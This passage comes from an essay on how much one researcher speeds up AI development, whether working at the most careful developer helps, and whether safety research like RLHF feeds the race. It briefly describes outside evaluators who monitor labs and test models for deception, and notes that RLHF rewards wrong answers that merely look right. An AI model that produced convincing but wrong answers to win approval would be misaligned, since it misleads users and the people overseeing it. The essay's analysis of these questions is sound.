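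The time that one researcher's work saves a developer shrinks as the developer grows, because a larger staff would have done the same work faster. Work that saves a company two hours today would save it about one hour once the company does research twice as fast.

### How realistic are the inputs?

Anthropic's 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers, so 2,000 technical staff is at least the right order of magnitude. If half of the employees are technical, the estimate of an average researcher's contribution falls from 1.75 to 1.3 hours. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. If Anthropic doubles its staff in the next year, which would be at the low end of the earlier growth rates, it will hire someone every two hours or so. A person who declines to join would then delay its headcount growth by about two hours.

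The exponent α is harder to estimate. Under this formula, a developer that spends its research budget optimally will spend a share α of it on staff, so the actual split between staff and compute gives a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending in general. That is probably too high for AI, because most research doesn't need billions of dollars' worth of chips.

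Anthropic's share prospectus suggests how far the split may have moved since then. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $900.9 billion of long-term commitments, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. If half of that annual sum pays for research and each employee costs $1 million a year, staff account for about a tenth of research costs. If each employee instead costs $10 million a year, the average $40 million shareholding spread over four years, staff account for half. An α of 0.4 is therefore possible but closer to the top of this range than the bottom.

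A fixed exponent may be the wrong model, because it assumes that people can always make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and staff by looking at how each company changed its ratio of the two as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, while if it is 0, the company needs both in fixed proportions and gains nothing by adding only one.

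The estimate was 2.58 with compute measured directly, and about 0 with compute measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The two results differ because models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. If the second result is right, one more researcher doesn't speed up AI development at all while experiments are the bottleneck, and speeds it up by up to 4.4 hours a year while people are the bottleneck.

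The data can't settle which is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That seems to conflict with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

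In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, The Decoder reports. At that rate, one person working full time could make training about 3.5 times faster in a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for the frontier, which is a comparable gain even though the industry has thousands of times as many people. METR considers its figure very uncertain, and contestants can borrow ideas that larger labs have published. Still, the comparison suggests that each person adds much less at the frontier, where experiments are expensive and many colleagues are looking for the same improvements.

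### Why a company would pay millions for two hours

A researcher's high pay is evidence that they are valuable to their employer, but it doesn't show that they speed up AI development a lot. If the employer has a large budget, even a tiny speed-up can be worth millions of dollars.

Suppose the developer with 2,000 staff spends $50 billion a year on research compute. At an α of 0.4, an average researcher adds 0.02 per cent to its progress. To get the same gain from chips, it would have to buy 0.033 per cent more of them, for about $17 million. It should therefore be willing to pay her up to $17 million a year, although her work brings forward a year's progress by less than two hours. At an α of 0.1, the limit is $2.8 million a year for a gain of 26 minutes.

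By the same arithmetic, an offer of $100 million a year would make sense for someone worth six average researchers at the higher α, or 36 at the lower one. Such an offer would show that the employer thinks some people are many times as productive as others, but not that anyone is worth a hundred colleagues.

Pay can also exceed what a person adds to progress. A company may pay to keep a researcher from joining a rival, or because a slightly better product would win customers from its rivals. Neither speeds up the industry as a whole. Pay in shares is even harder to interpret, because much of an early employee's wealth comes from a rise in the share price that neither side expected when they agreed on the pay. But pay can understate a person's value if few companies compete to hire her.

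80,000 Hours takes high pay combined with rapid hiring as a sign that talent is scarce. This combination is better evidence than high pay alone, because a profession that limits its numbers can also pay well, and a newcomer to such a profession adds no jobs. The combination suggests that a good recruit adds closer to one job than zero, but we can't infer from it how much each job speeds up research.

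### Changing employers, joining and leaving

A researcher who moves from one developer to another affects the lead between them twice as much as a newcomer to the industry would, but at first doesn't change the industry's total labour. If both companies have 2,000 technical staff, her old employer slows by 0.02 per cent and her new one speeds up by the same amount, so their relative position shifts by about 3.5 hours a year. If she joins a rival with only 500 staff, that company speeds up by 0.08 per cent, or seven hours a year. The industry's total labour grows by one person if her old employer later replaces her with someone from outside AI. If it hires from a third developer instead, the total stays the same and that developer has a vacancy to fill.

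Joining or leaving the industry changes its total workforce, but by less than one person. The elasticities apply to departures as well as arrivals, so when a researcher leaves, pay rises slightly and draws others in. If her departure removes half a job, a developer with 2,000 staff loses 53 minutes of progress a year. It may lose somewhat more at first, while the post is empty and then while her replacement is learning.

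Many people acting at once would have a larger effect. If a tenth of the staff left on the same day and the developer couldn't replace them, its progress would slow by 4 per cent, or about two weeks a year. Historical cases are more useful than this kind of calculation for judging what employees have achieved by acting together.

### Ideas spread between companies

A researcher's work also helps her employer's rivals, who learn from published papers, from people who change jobs and from the products themselves. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That share would be roughly $2 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months. Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers.

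When a researcher's ideas spread to rival developers, she adds less to her employer's lead and more to the speed of the whole field. If four developers have 2,000 technical staff each, and one hires an average researcher and keeps all her findings secret, it gains 0.02 per cent on its rivals and the average speed of the four rises by 0.005 per cent. If each rival instead gets half the benefit of her ideas, the lead grows by 0.01 per cent a year and average speed rises by 0.0125 per cent. In this example, someone who joins a careful company to help it stay ahead therefore adds half as much to its lead, and speeds up the industry two and a half times as much, as she would if her findings stayed secret.

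Ideas that leak from a leading lab help a rival with a huge stock of chips more than they help a small start-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new training methods have improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones.

Many discoveries would also have happened anyway. If another team would have found the same method three months later, its discoverer deserves credit for three months of its use. This is replaceability applied to ideas rather than jobs. It may reduce the effect of a brilliant researcher more than that of a good administrator, because several labs are looking for the next training method, but only a company's own staff can run its computing cluster.

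### When AI does the research

AI has taken over much of the work, according to developers' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to pasting in chatbot snippets, then to letting agents write entire files. In September 2026, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint, and over the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

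Claude also "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a list of criticisms that includes this figure, along with Amodei's reply. Amodei regards this use of Claude as ordinary business that predates his call for the industry to slow down.

These figures don't measure how much faster research goes, since 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress. Even if AI made every researcher 45 times as productive, each would still be one of 2,000 and would still add 0.02 per cent. Each researcher's contribution would still be two hours a year, though those hours would contain far more progress than before.

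Her share does change if AI systems can do her job. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the labs' workforces will grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, most of them AI. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a sufficiently good AI is interchangeable with a human researcher. If the developer with 2,000 staff adds 100,000 such AI workers, one more person saves it about two minutes a year.

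People matter more, however, if AI can do most of the work but not all of it. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which needs the same amount of human work. If AI does nine of them almost instantly, everyone can work on the tenth, and progress depends only on how quickly they finish it. One more person among 2,000 then speeds up progress by 0.05 per cent, or 4.4 hours a year, which is two and a half times the original estimate. Once AI can do the tenth stage as well, her contribution falls to minutes a year.

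*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model that shows when each effect wins. Research consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do, and a shortage of one can't easily be made up with more of another. As the technology improves by 1 per cent, the amount of AI research work that each chip can do rises by η per cent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. If σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another, it follows that people's influence on progress grows roughly when

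η(1 − σ) > μ,

once AI does most of the tasks. With σ at 0.5 and η at 2, people gain influence if μ is 0.5 and lose it if μ is 1.5. In other words, staff gain leverage while AI gets faster at what it can already do, and lose it when AI learns to do what they do.

METR's researchers found some signs that AI was still in the first stage this spring. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents so far have mostly found the improvements that are easy to reach. The Decoder reports that when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a speedrun record from March, the models made only small contributions. Newer models may well do better.

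Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it has risen lately. If they are right, developers still need more people or chips to keep accelerating, so staff have not yet lost their leverage. But METR (2026) calls the estimate "very loose", considers the effect of better models on research the most uncertain step, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

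AI companies are trying to make AI development less dependent on human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Success would make most researchers' labour much less important, though chips could still limit the speed of research. The people who decide how those chips are used would then have far more influence than anyone who merely threatened to quit.

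Employees may keep some influence that doesn't depend on their labour. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares that lets staff vote on certain limited matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that chooses most of the company's board.

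## Does it help to work for the most careful developer?

A researcher who speeds up her employer by only a few hours a year may still want those hours to go to the developer she trusts most. Anthropic's founders reasoned similarly when they started a company to compete with the one they had left. In the race models, adding a competitor usually makes everyone less safe, so the founders' plan can work only if a careful company also makes its rivals more careful. So far, rivals have followed Anthropic's example mostly where doing so required little sacrifice. Anthropic has sometimes given up part of its lead, but it has dropped a written promise that could have forced it to do so.

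### The case for staying at the frontier

The argument for working at the most careful developer has four steps. Several companies and states can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not a careful company takes part. Its danger will depend on how its builders train, test and restrain it. A careful company at the frontier can improve what the others do, because it can set an example, study the most advanced models and speak to governments with authority. So anyone who strengthens that company, for instance by working there, reduces the risk.

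Amodei calls the third step a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match any practice that helps Anthropic recruit. Detailed public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. He claims that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk. He insists that the "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

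That claim could be false even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, because a careful company can still make everyone go faster. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a third competitor would have to cut the risk of disaster by about a tenth, through its own conduct and its influence on the others, to offset the risk added by its entry.

One critic, Karpf (2026), denies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that any particular AI future is inevitable. He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change which direction that is. This is a good reason for a government not to treat the race as fixed. It has less force for an individual applicant, who can do little to change the other companies' plans, though it might persuade her to work on regulation instead.

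The commentator Liron Shapira disputes the third step, arguing that if the people who worry most about AI build it anyway, they make it acceptable for anybody to build it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him alongside Rob Miles, his opponent in a debate. Miles thinks Anthropic is well placed to handle the safety problem but would prefer that nobody were moving towards superintelligence. These views are consistent, since one company can be the best competitor in a race even if the race shouldn't be happening.

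Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the same step for a different reason. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, so rivals that rise to meet them will still be unsafe and will also have sped up. He points out that Amodei's strategy depends on the belief that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

This disagreement about how hard the problem is may matter more than any disagreement about Anthropic's character. As an invented example, suppose that spreading good practice would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 10 per cent if the problem is manageable, but only to 28 per cent if it is very hard, and that the extra speed adds 5 percentage points in either case. The strategy then lowers the risk by 15 points in the first case and raises it by 3 in the second, so it is worth pursuing if the chance that the problem is manageable is above one in six.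 If the extra speed adds 10 points instead, that chance has to be above 44 per cent. Two people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can therefore disagree about whether to work there.

### Three companies with safety in mind

DeepMind started in London in 2010, when few serious researchers would admit to working on general AI. One of its founders, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google already owned Google Brain, so it soon had two strong AI groups, and the sale did not create a new rival for it. But DeepMind helped make general AI a respectable goal. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, drew money and talent into the field.

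OpenAI began in 2015 largely as a response to Google. In an email to Elon Musk that May, which later came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. These are the first two steps of the argument that Anthropic's founders later used against OpenAI. OpenAI started as a non-profit, and in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first.

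OpenAI's founding added a competitor, but its effect on the pace of AI development is harder to measure. ChatGPT set off the commercial boom in November 2022, and five months later Google merged Brain and DeepMind to compete better. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT depends on, in 2017, and Google had its own unreleased chatbots. Someone else would probably have released a popular chatbot before long. Nobody knows whether OpenAI brought the boom forward by months or by years.

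Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their company in 2021. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that some in Silicon Valley credit Amodei, one of those founders, with pioneering GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT grew. So one of the people most worried about AI helped build the system behind the AI boom, at a company whose charter made many promises about safety. This is a reason for caution about doing capabilities work for a careful employer, because the results may outlast the employer's carefulness or the researcher's time there.

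OpenAI lost some of its best researchers in the split, which presumably slowed it at first, but it also gained a third strong competitor, which presumably sped it up later. By July 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached nearly $4.5 billion, up from $1.4 billion in March, giving OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. Nobody knows how careful OpenAI would have been if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

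Musk used much the same argument when he started xAI in 2023. Any group that trusts itself more than it trusts the leading developer can make this argument, and some of those groups will be wrong. Suppose five groups consider founding a safer competitor, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of mistakenly concluding that doing so would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even though each group is usually right. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

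### What rivals have copied

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls the first of its kind. Under such a policy, a developer tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and releases it only once the safeguards are strong enough for the risk.

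OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reasons besides Anthropic's example to write similar frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and around the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks. Anthropic probably sped up the policies and shaped their content, but some version would probably have appeared without it.

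The embedded evaluators are a cleaner test because OpenAI followed Anthropic so quickly. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other two steps he proposed, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, need other people's consent. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators this access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also called pacing a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI.

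Both companies then bargained over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to unnamed sources quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express), both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

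NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms with METR that Anthropic announced later that month. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, a company and former non-profit that tests models for deception, set out its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

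| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI has to know before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
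| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information; findings from staff conversations need its confirmation or independent proof |

METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI's fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

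The other pilots at OpenAI are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that credible outsiders are getting in at all. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish.

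Amodei's essay almost certainly prompted Altman's pledge, but other pressures may explain why OpenAI carried out part of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord. In the same week, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A careful company's example seems to work best when governments and bad publicity also push other companies to be careful.

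Its authority with governments has limits too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would favour his company. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. But officials can dismiss a market leader's warning as commercially motivated more easily than a warning from someone with nothing to sell.

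### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy contained promises that would have been expensive to keep, including one to define the safeguards for each level of risk before building models that reached the level below. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy specified which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. That policy did not include the detailed warning tests that the original had promised.

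The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The revision follows from the argument for staying at the frontier. If it is very important that a careful company leads, it should not stop while a careless one is close behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But a company can use the same reasoning to excuse dropping any safeguard that slows it down, so an employee who joined because of the safeguards can't count on them when the race is close, which is when they matter most.

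Anthropic's influence could lower safety standards as well as raise them if other companies look to it for the least they can respectably do. Mowshowitz reprints a charge by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first developer to write a second, weaker safety framework to satisfy the law, and that this framework has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally.

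Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but this is one executive's statement of intent. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. The company's own policy may soon provide a test of that intent. A METR review of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November, found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is highly uncertain, and Mowshowitz gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

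METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks this already crosses the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. He also acknowledged heavy redactions, which he defended by saying the details could help others go faster. The review shows that Anthropic still accelerated, even though it was unusually willing to let outsiders document its acceleration.

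### A letter from a former employee

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the belief in staying ahead gradually changed the company. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

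He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers better models to imitate, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks its distrust of OpenAI and its hawkish view of China have made cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so its staff have less reason to race if they see their rivals more charitably. This gives them a motive to think badly of those rivals.

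This is an objection to the second step of the argument, that it matters greatly who leads. As evidence that rivals deserve more trust, Zarkesh points to OpenAI's recent publication of its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers guard these figures because they reveal how fast the underlying models are improving, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. If he is right about the publication's importance, a company that few people call the most careful has just set a norm of its own. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer limits based on perplexity for commercial reasons.

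Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much faster Anthropic made the race, and his account of its culture comes from one person. But he isn't hostile to the company, and he thinks Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises the delay to the next model, the embedded evaluators and the transfer of capabilities researchers to safety work. His account of the company's drift also fits the public record. Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", while Amodei wrote in November that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Staff who believe the first statement will find a delay much harder to accept than staff who believe the second.

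Anthropic does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The nearest thing to an answer is Amodei's second essay, published four days after the letter. He admits to many mistakes in managing the tension between leading and accelerating the field, but says the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

### How an applicant can judge a developer

Almost every developer says it takes safety seriously, so an applicant learns more from actions that a careless company would be unwilling to take. Suppose she thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 80 per cent of careless ones would publish a safety policy, seeing one should raise her confidence that the developer is careful only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of careful companies but only 10 per cent of careless ones would give up months of their lead, seeing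 a developer do so should raise her confidence from 50 to 86 per cent.

Anthropic has done several things of the second kind. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these had real costs but thinks that in several cases circumstances forced the company to act. If a careless company would have had to do the same thing, doing it is no evidence of care, so an applicant needs to know what else the company could have done.

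She should also ask whether anyone outside Anthropic can verify the delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for its next model or will see the day pretraining begins. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues during the delay. But Anthropic had told investors in its October share filing about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though it is hard to judge how much it sets Anthropic back. An embedded evaluator with METR's access could confirm the next delay.

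An applicant can check a company's promises more easily than its motives, because she can compare old versions of a policy with the current one. She can see whether the company kept each commitment when doing so became difficult, and whether it announced changes or left readers to find them. She can also check whether the people a governance body is meant to restrain can overrule it, as Anthropic's founders and employees together apparently can with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If they can, the body offers little protection, even if it has the formal power to stop a release.

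A developer's staff know it best, but their opinions are a biased sample. Suppose that half of all qualified people think a company does more good than harm, and that 80 per cent of the doubters refuse to join or soon leave. Then the staff includes 10 doubters for every 50 supporters, and 83 per cent of employees approve of the company even though qualified people are evenly split. Anthropic's staff also have large shareholdings to protect. Zarkesh adds that people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He says he didn't recognise how much this discomfort had affected his reasoning until he left.

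Former employees are biased too, since disappointed people are more likely to leave and to write about it. An applicant can learn more from both current and former employees by asking about particular events, such as the last time a safety concern delayed a release and who made the decision. Statements against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that, after Coxon resigned, some senior staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. They risked money and their careers by saying so, which makes them more credible about the danger than a colleague who says that all is well.

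## Does safety research slow the race or feed it?

Safety research feeds the race when it turns an unreliable model into a product people will pay for, and slows it when it gives a developer or a government a reason to wait. People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It probably brought powerful AI closer by days or weeks, which may have been justified by what safety researchers gained from it. The same speed-up would do much more harm today.

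### Four ways to feed the race

Safety research feeds the race most directly by making models more useful. A model that does what its users ask is worth more than an equally knowledgeable one that ignores them. 80,000 Hours thinks fine-tuning a finished model does less to bring transformative AI closer than scaling up the next one. But better products also attract investment, which pays for the next model.

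Safety work can also remove an obstacle to release. A company can't sell a chatbot that insults its customers, so fixing that behavior also makes the product sellable. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy made this link explicit by tying each release to adequate safeguards. Under such a rule, a safeguards team that finishes a month early may bring the release forward by a month.

A developer with a respected safety team can more easily reassure regulators and customers. A legislator who reads a long report of careful tests may see less need for a law, and a bank may sign a contract it would otherwise have refused. This does harm only if people are more reassured than the tests justify.

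Safety work also helps developers recruit. Some people will join a developer only if they believe it is careful, and not all of them end up doing safety work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles instead.

In the race models described earlier, safety work can also have the opposite effect, by making restraint easier to sustain and corner-cutting less rewarding.

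### What human feedback does

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose authors included Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg, offered a way round this. A person looks at two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second system, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each example a score r. It predicts that the person will prefer A to B with probability

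1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores one point more, and to 88 per cent if A scores two points more. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made, then trains the original system by trial and error to earn high scores. The reward model scores the attempts, so people don't have to judge every one. Five thousand human judgements took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

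Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI as a step towards a harder problem, supervising AI systems whose work people couldn't fully assess. He expected that people would eventually have to do this, perhaps by getting other AI systems to break the work into parts or argue about its flaws. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted a working version so that they could study those problems.

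RLHF rewards whatever the judges approve of, including wrong answers that look right. Because of this weakness, few safety researchers regard it as a full solution to alignment, and critics call it a way to hide problems.

OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that continued text well but followed instructions unreliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the retrained one 85 per cent of the time. That fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so a skilled user could get part of the benefit without retraining. The small model was better than the large one at giving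 people what they asked for, though it knew no more, and that ability is most of what people pay for in a chat product.

### Did it start the boom?

Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and many people in AI safety wondered whether one of their own methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had caused this. Christiano defended his work on RLHF in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which led to a long argument in the comments.

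He argued that safety researchers probably contributed little of the total progress, because they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. Somebody would have developed RLHF for commercial reasons sooner or later. Avoiding it would also have left the public unaware of what language models could do, and investment would have risen more abruptly when people found out. He likened keeping AI unhelpful, in order to slow its development, to keeping taxes painful so that voters will oppose them. In response to the concern that RLHF hides problems, he said that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that developers would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

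Christiano's main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought the free and simple chat interface mattered more. He expected that a model trained to imitate good conversations, with no reward model, would have been about as successful.

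The evidence on this point is thin. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 largely by imitation and released another, trained with RLHF, just before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was a real but modest improvement, though the two versions may also have differed in other ways. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, as an example of the result without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

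The two disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that as plausible and guessed that it would bring advanced AI one to two weeks closer. He thought that advanced AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought it a few days closer. That is far more than an average researcher's few hours a year, but he also guessed that he was among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most.

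The critic thought investment following ChatGPT was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it goes directly towards general AI. That would raise one to two weeks to three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse, which an average in weeks doesn't capture well.

### When is a speed-up worth it?

Another objection is that Christiano's work on RLHF either achieved nothing for safety, because others would have developed it anyway, or sped up AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner. This applies to both the benefits and the harm, so one has to compare them.

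Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and a new method brings powerful AI two weeks closer. The field loses 2,000 person-weeks of preparation, or about 38 person-years. If the method also makes 200 of those people 20 per cent more productive for a year, it adds 40 person-years, roughly offsetting the loss. If the field had 10,000 people and the benefit stayed the same, the loss would be almost ten times the gain.

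This supports Christiano's view of his early work, since few people were preparing for advanced AI in 2018 and losing a week did little harm. It is a weaker defence of similar work now, because more people are working on safety, governments are negotiating, and the last weeks before a dangerous system arrives may be more valuable than earlier ones. Christiano doesn't think that improving RLHF is automatically good for safety. He wants researchers to show that their project addresses an important failure, such as a model failing to report correct information it has learned.

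### Could preventing accidents make things worse?

Some philosophers think safety work has a cost even when it doesn't improve a single product. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her fall from higher up, so a kind bystander should refuse. They then make the same argument about AI:

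1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

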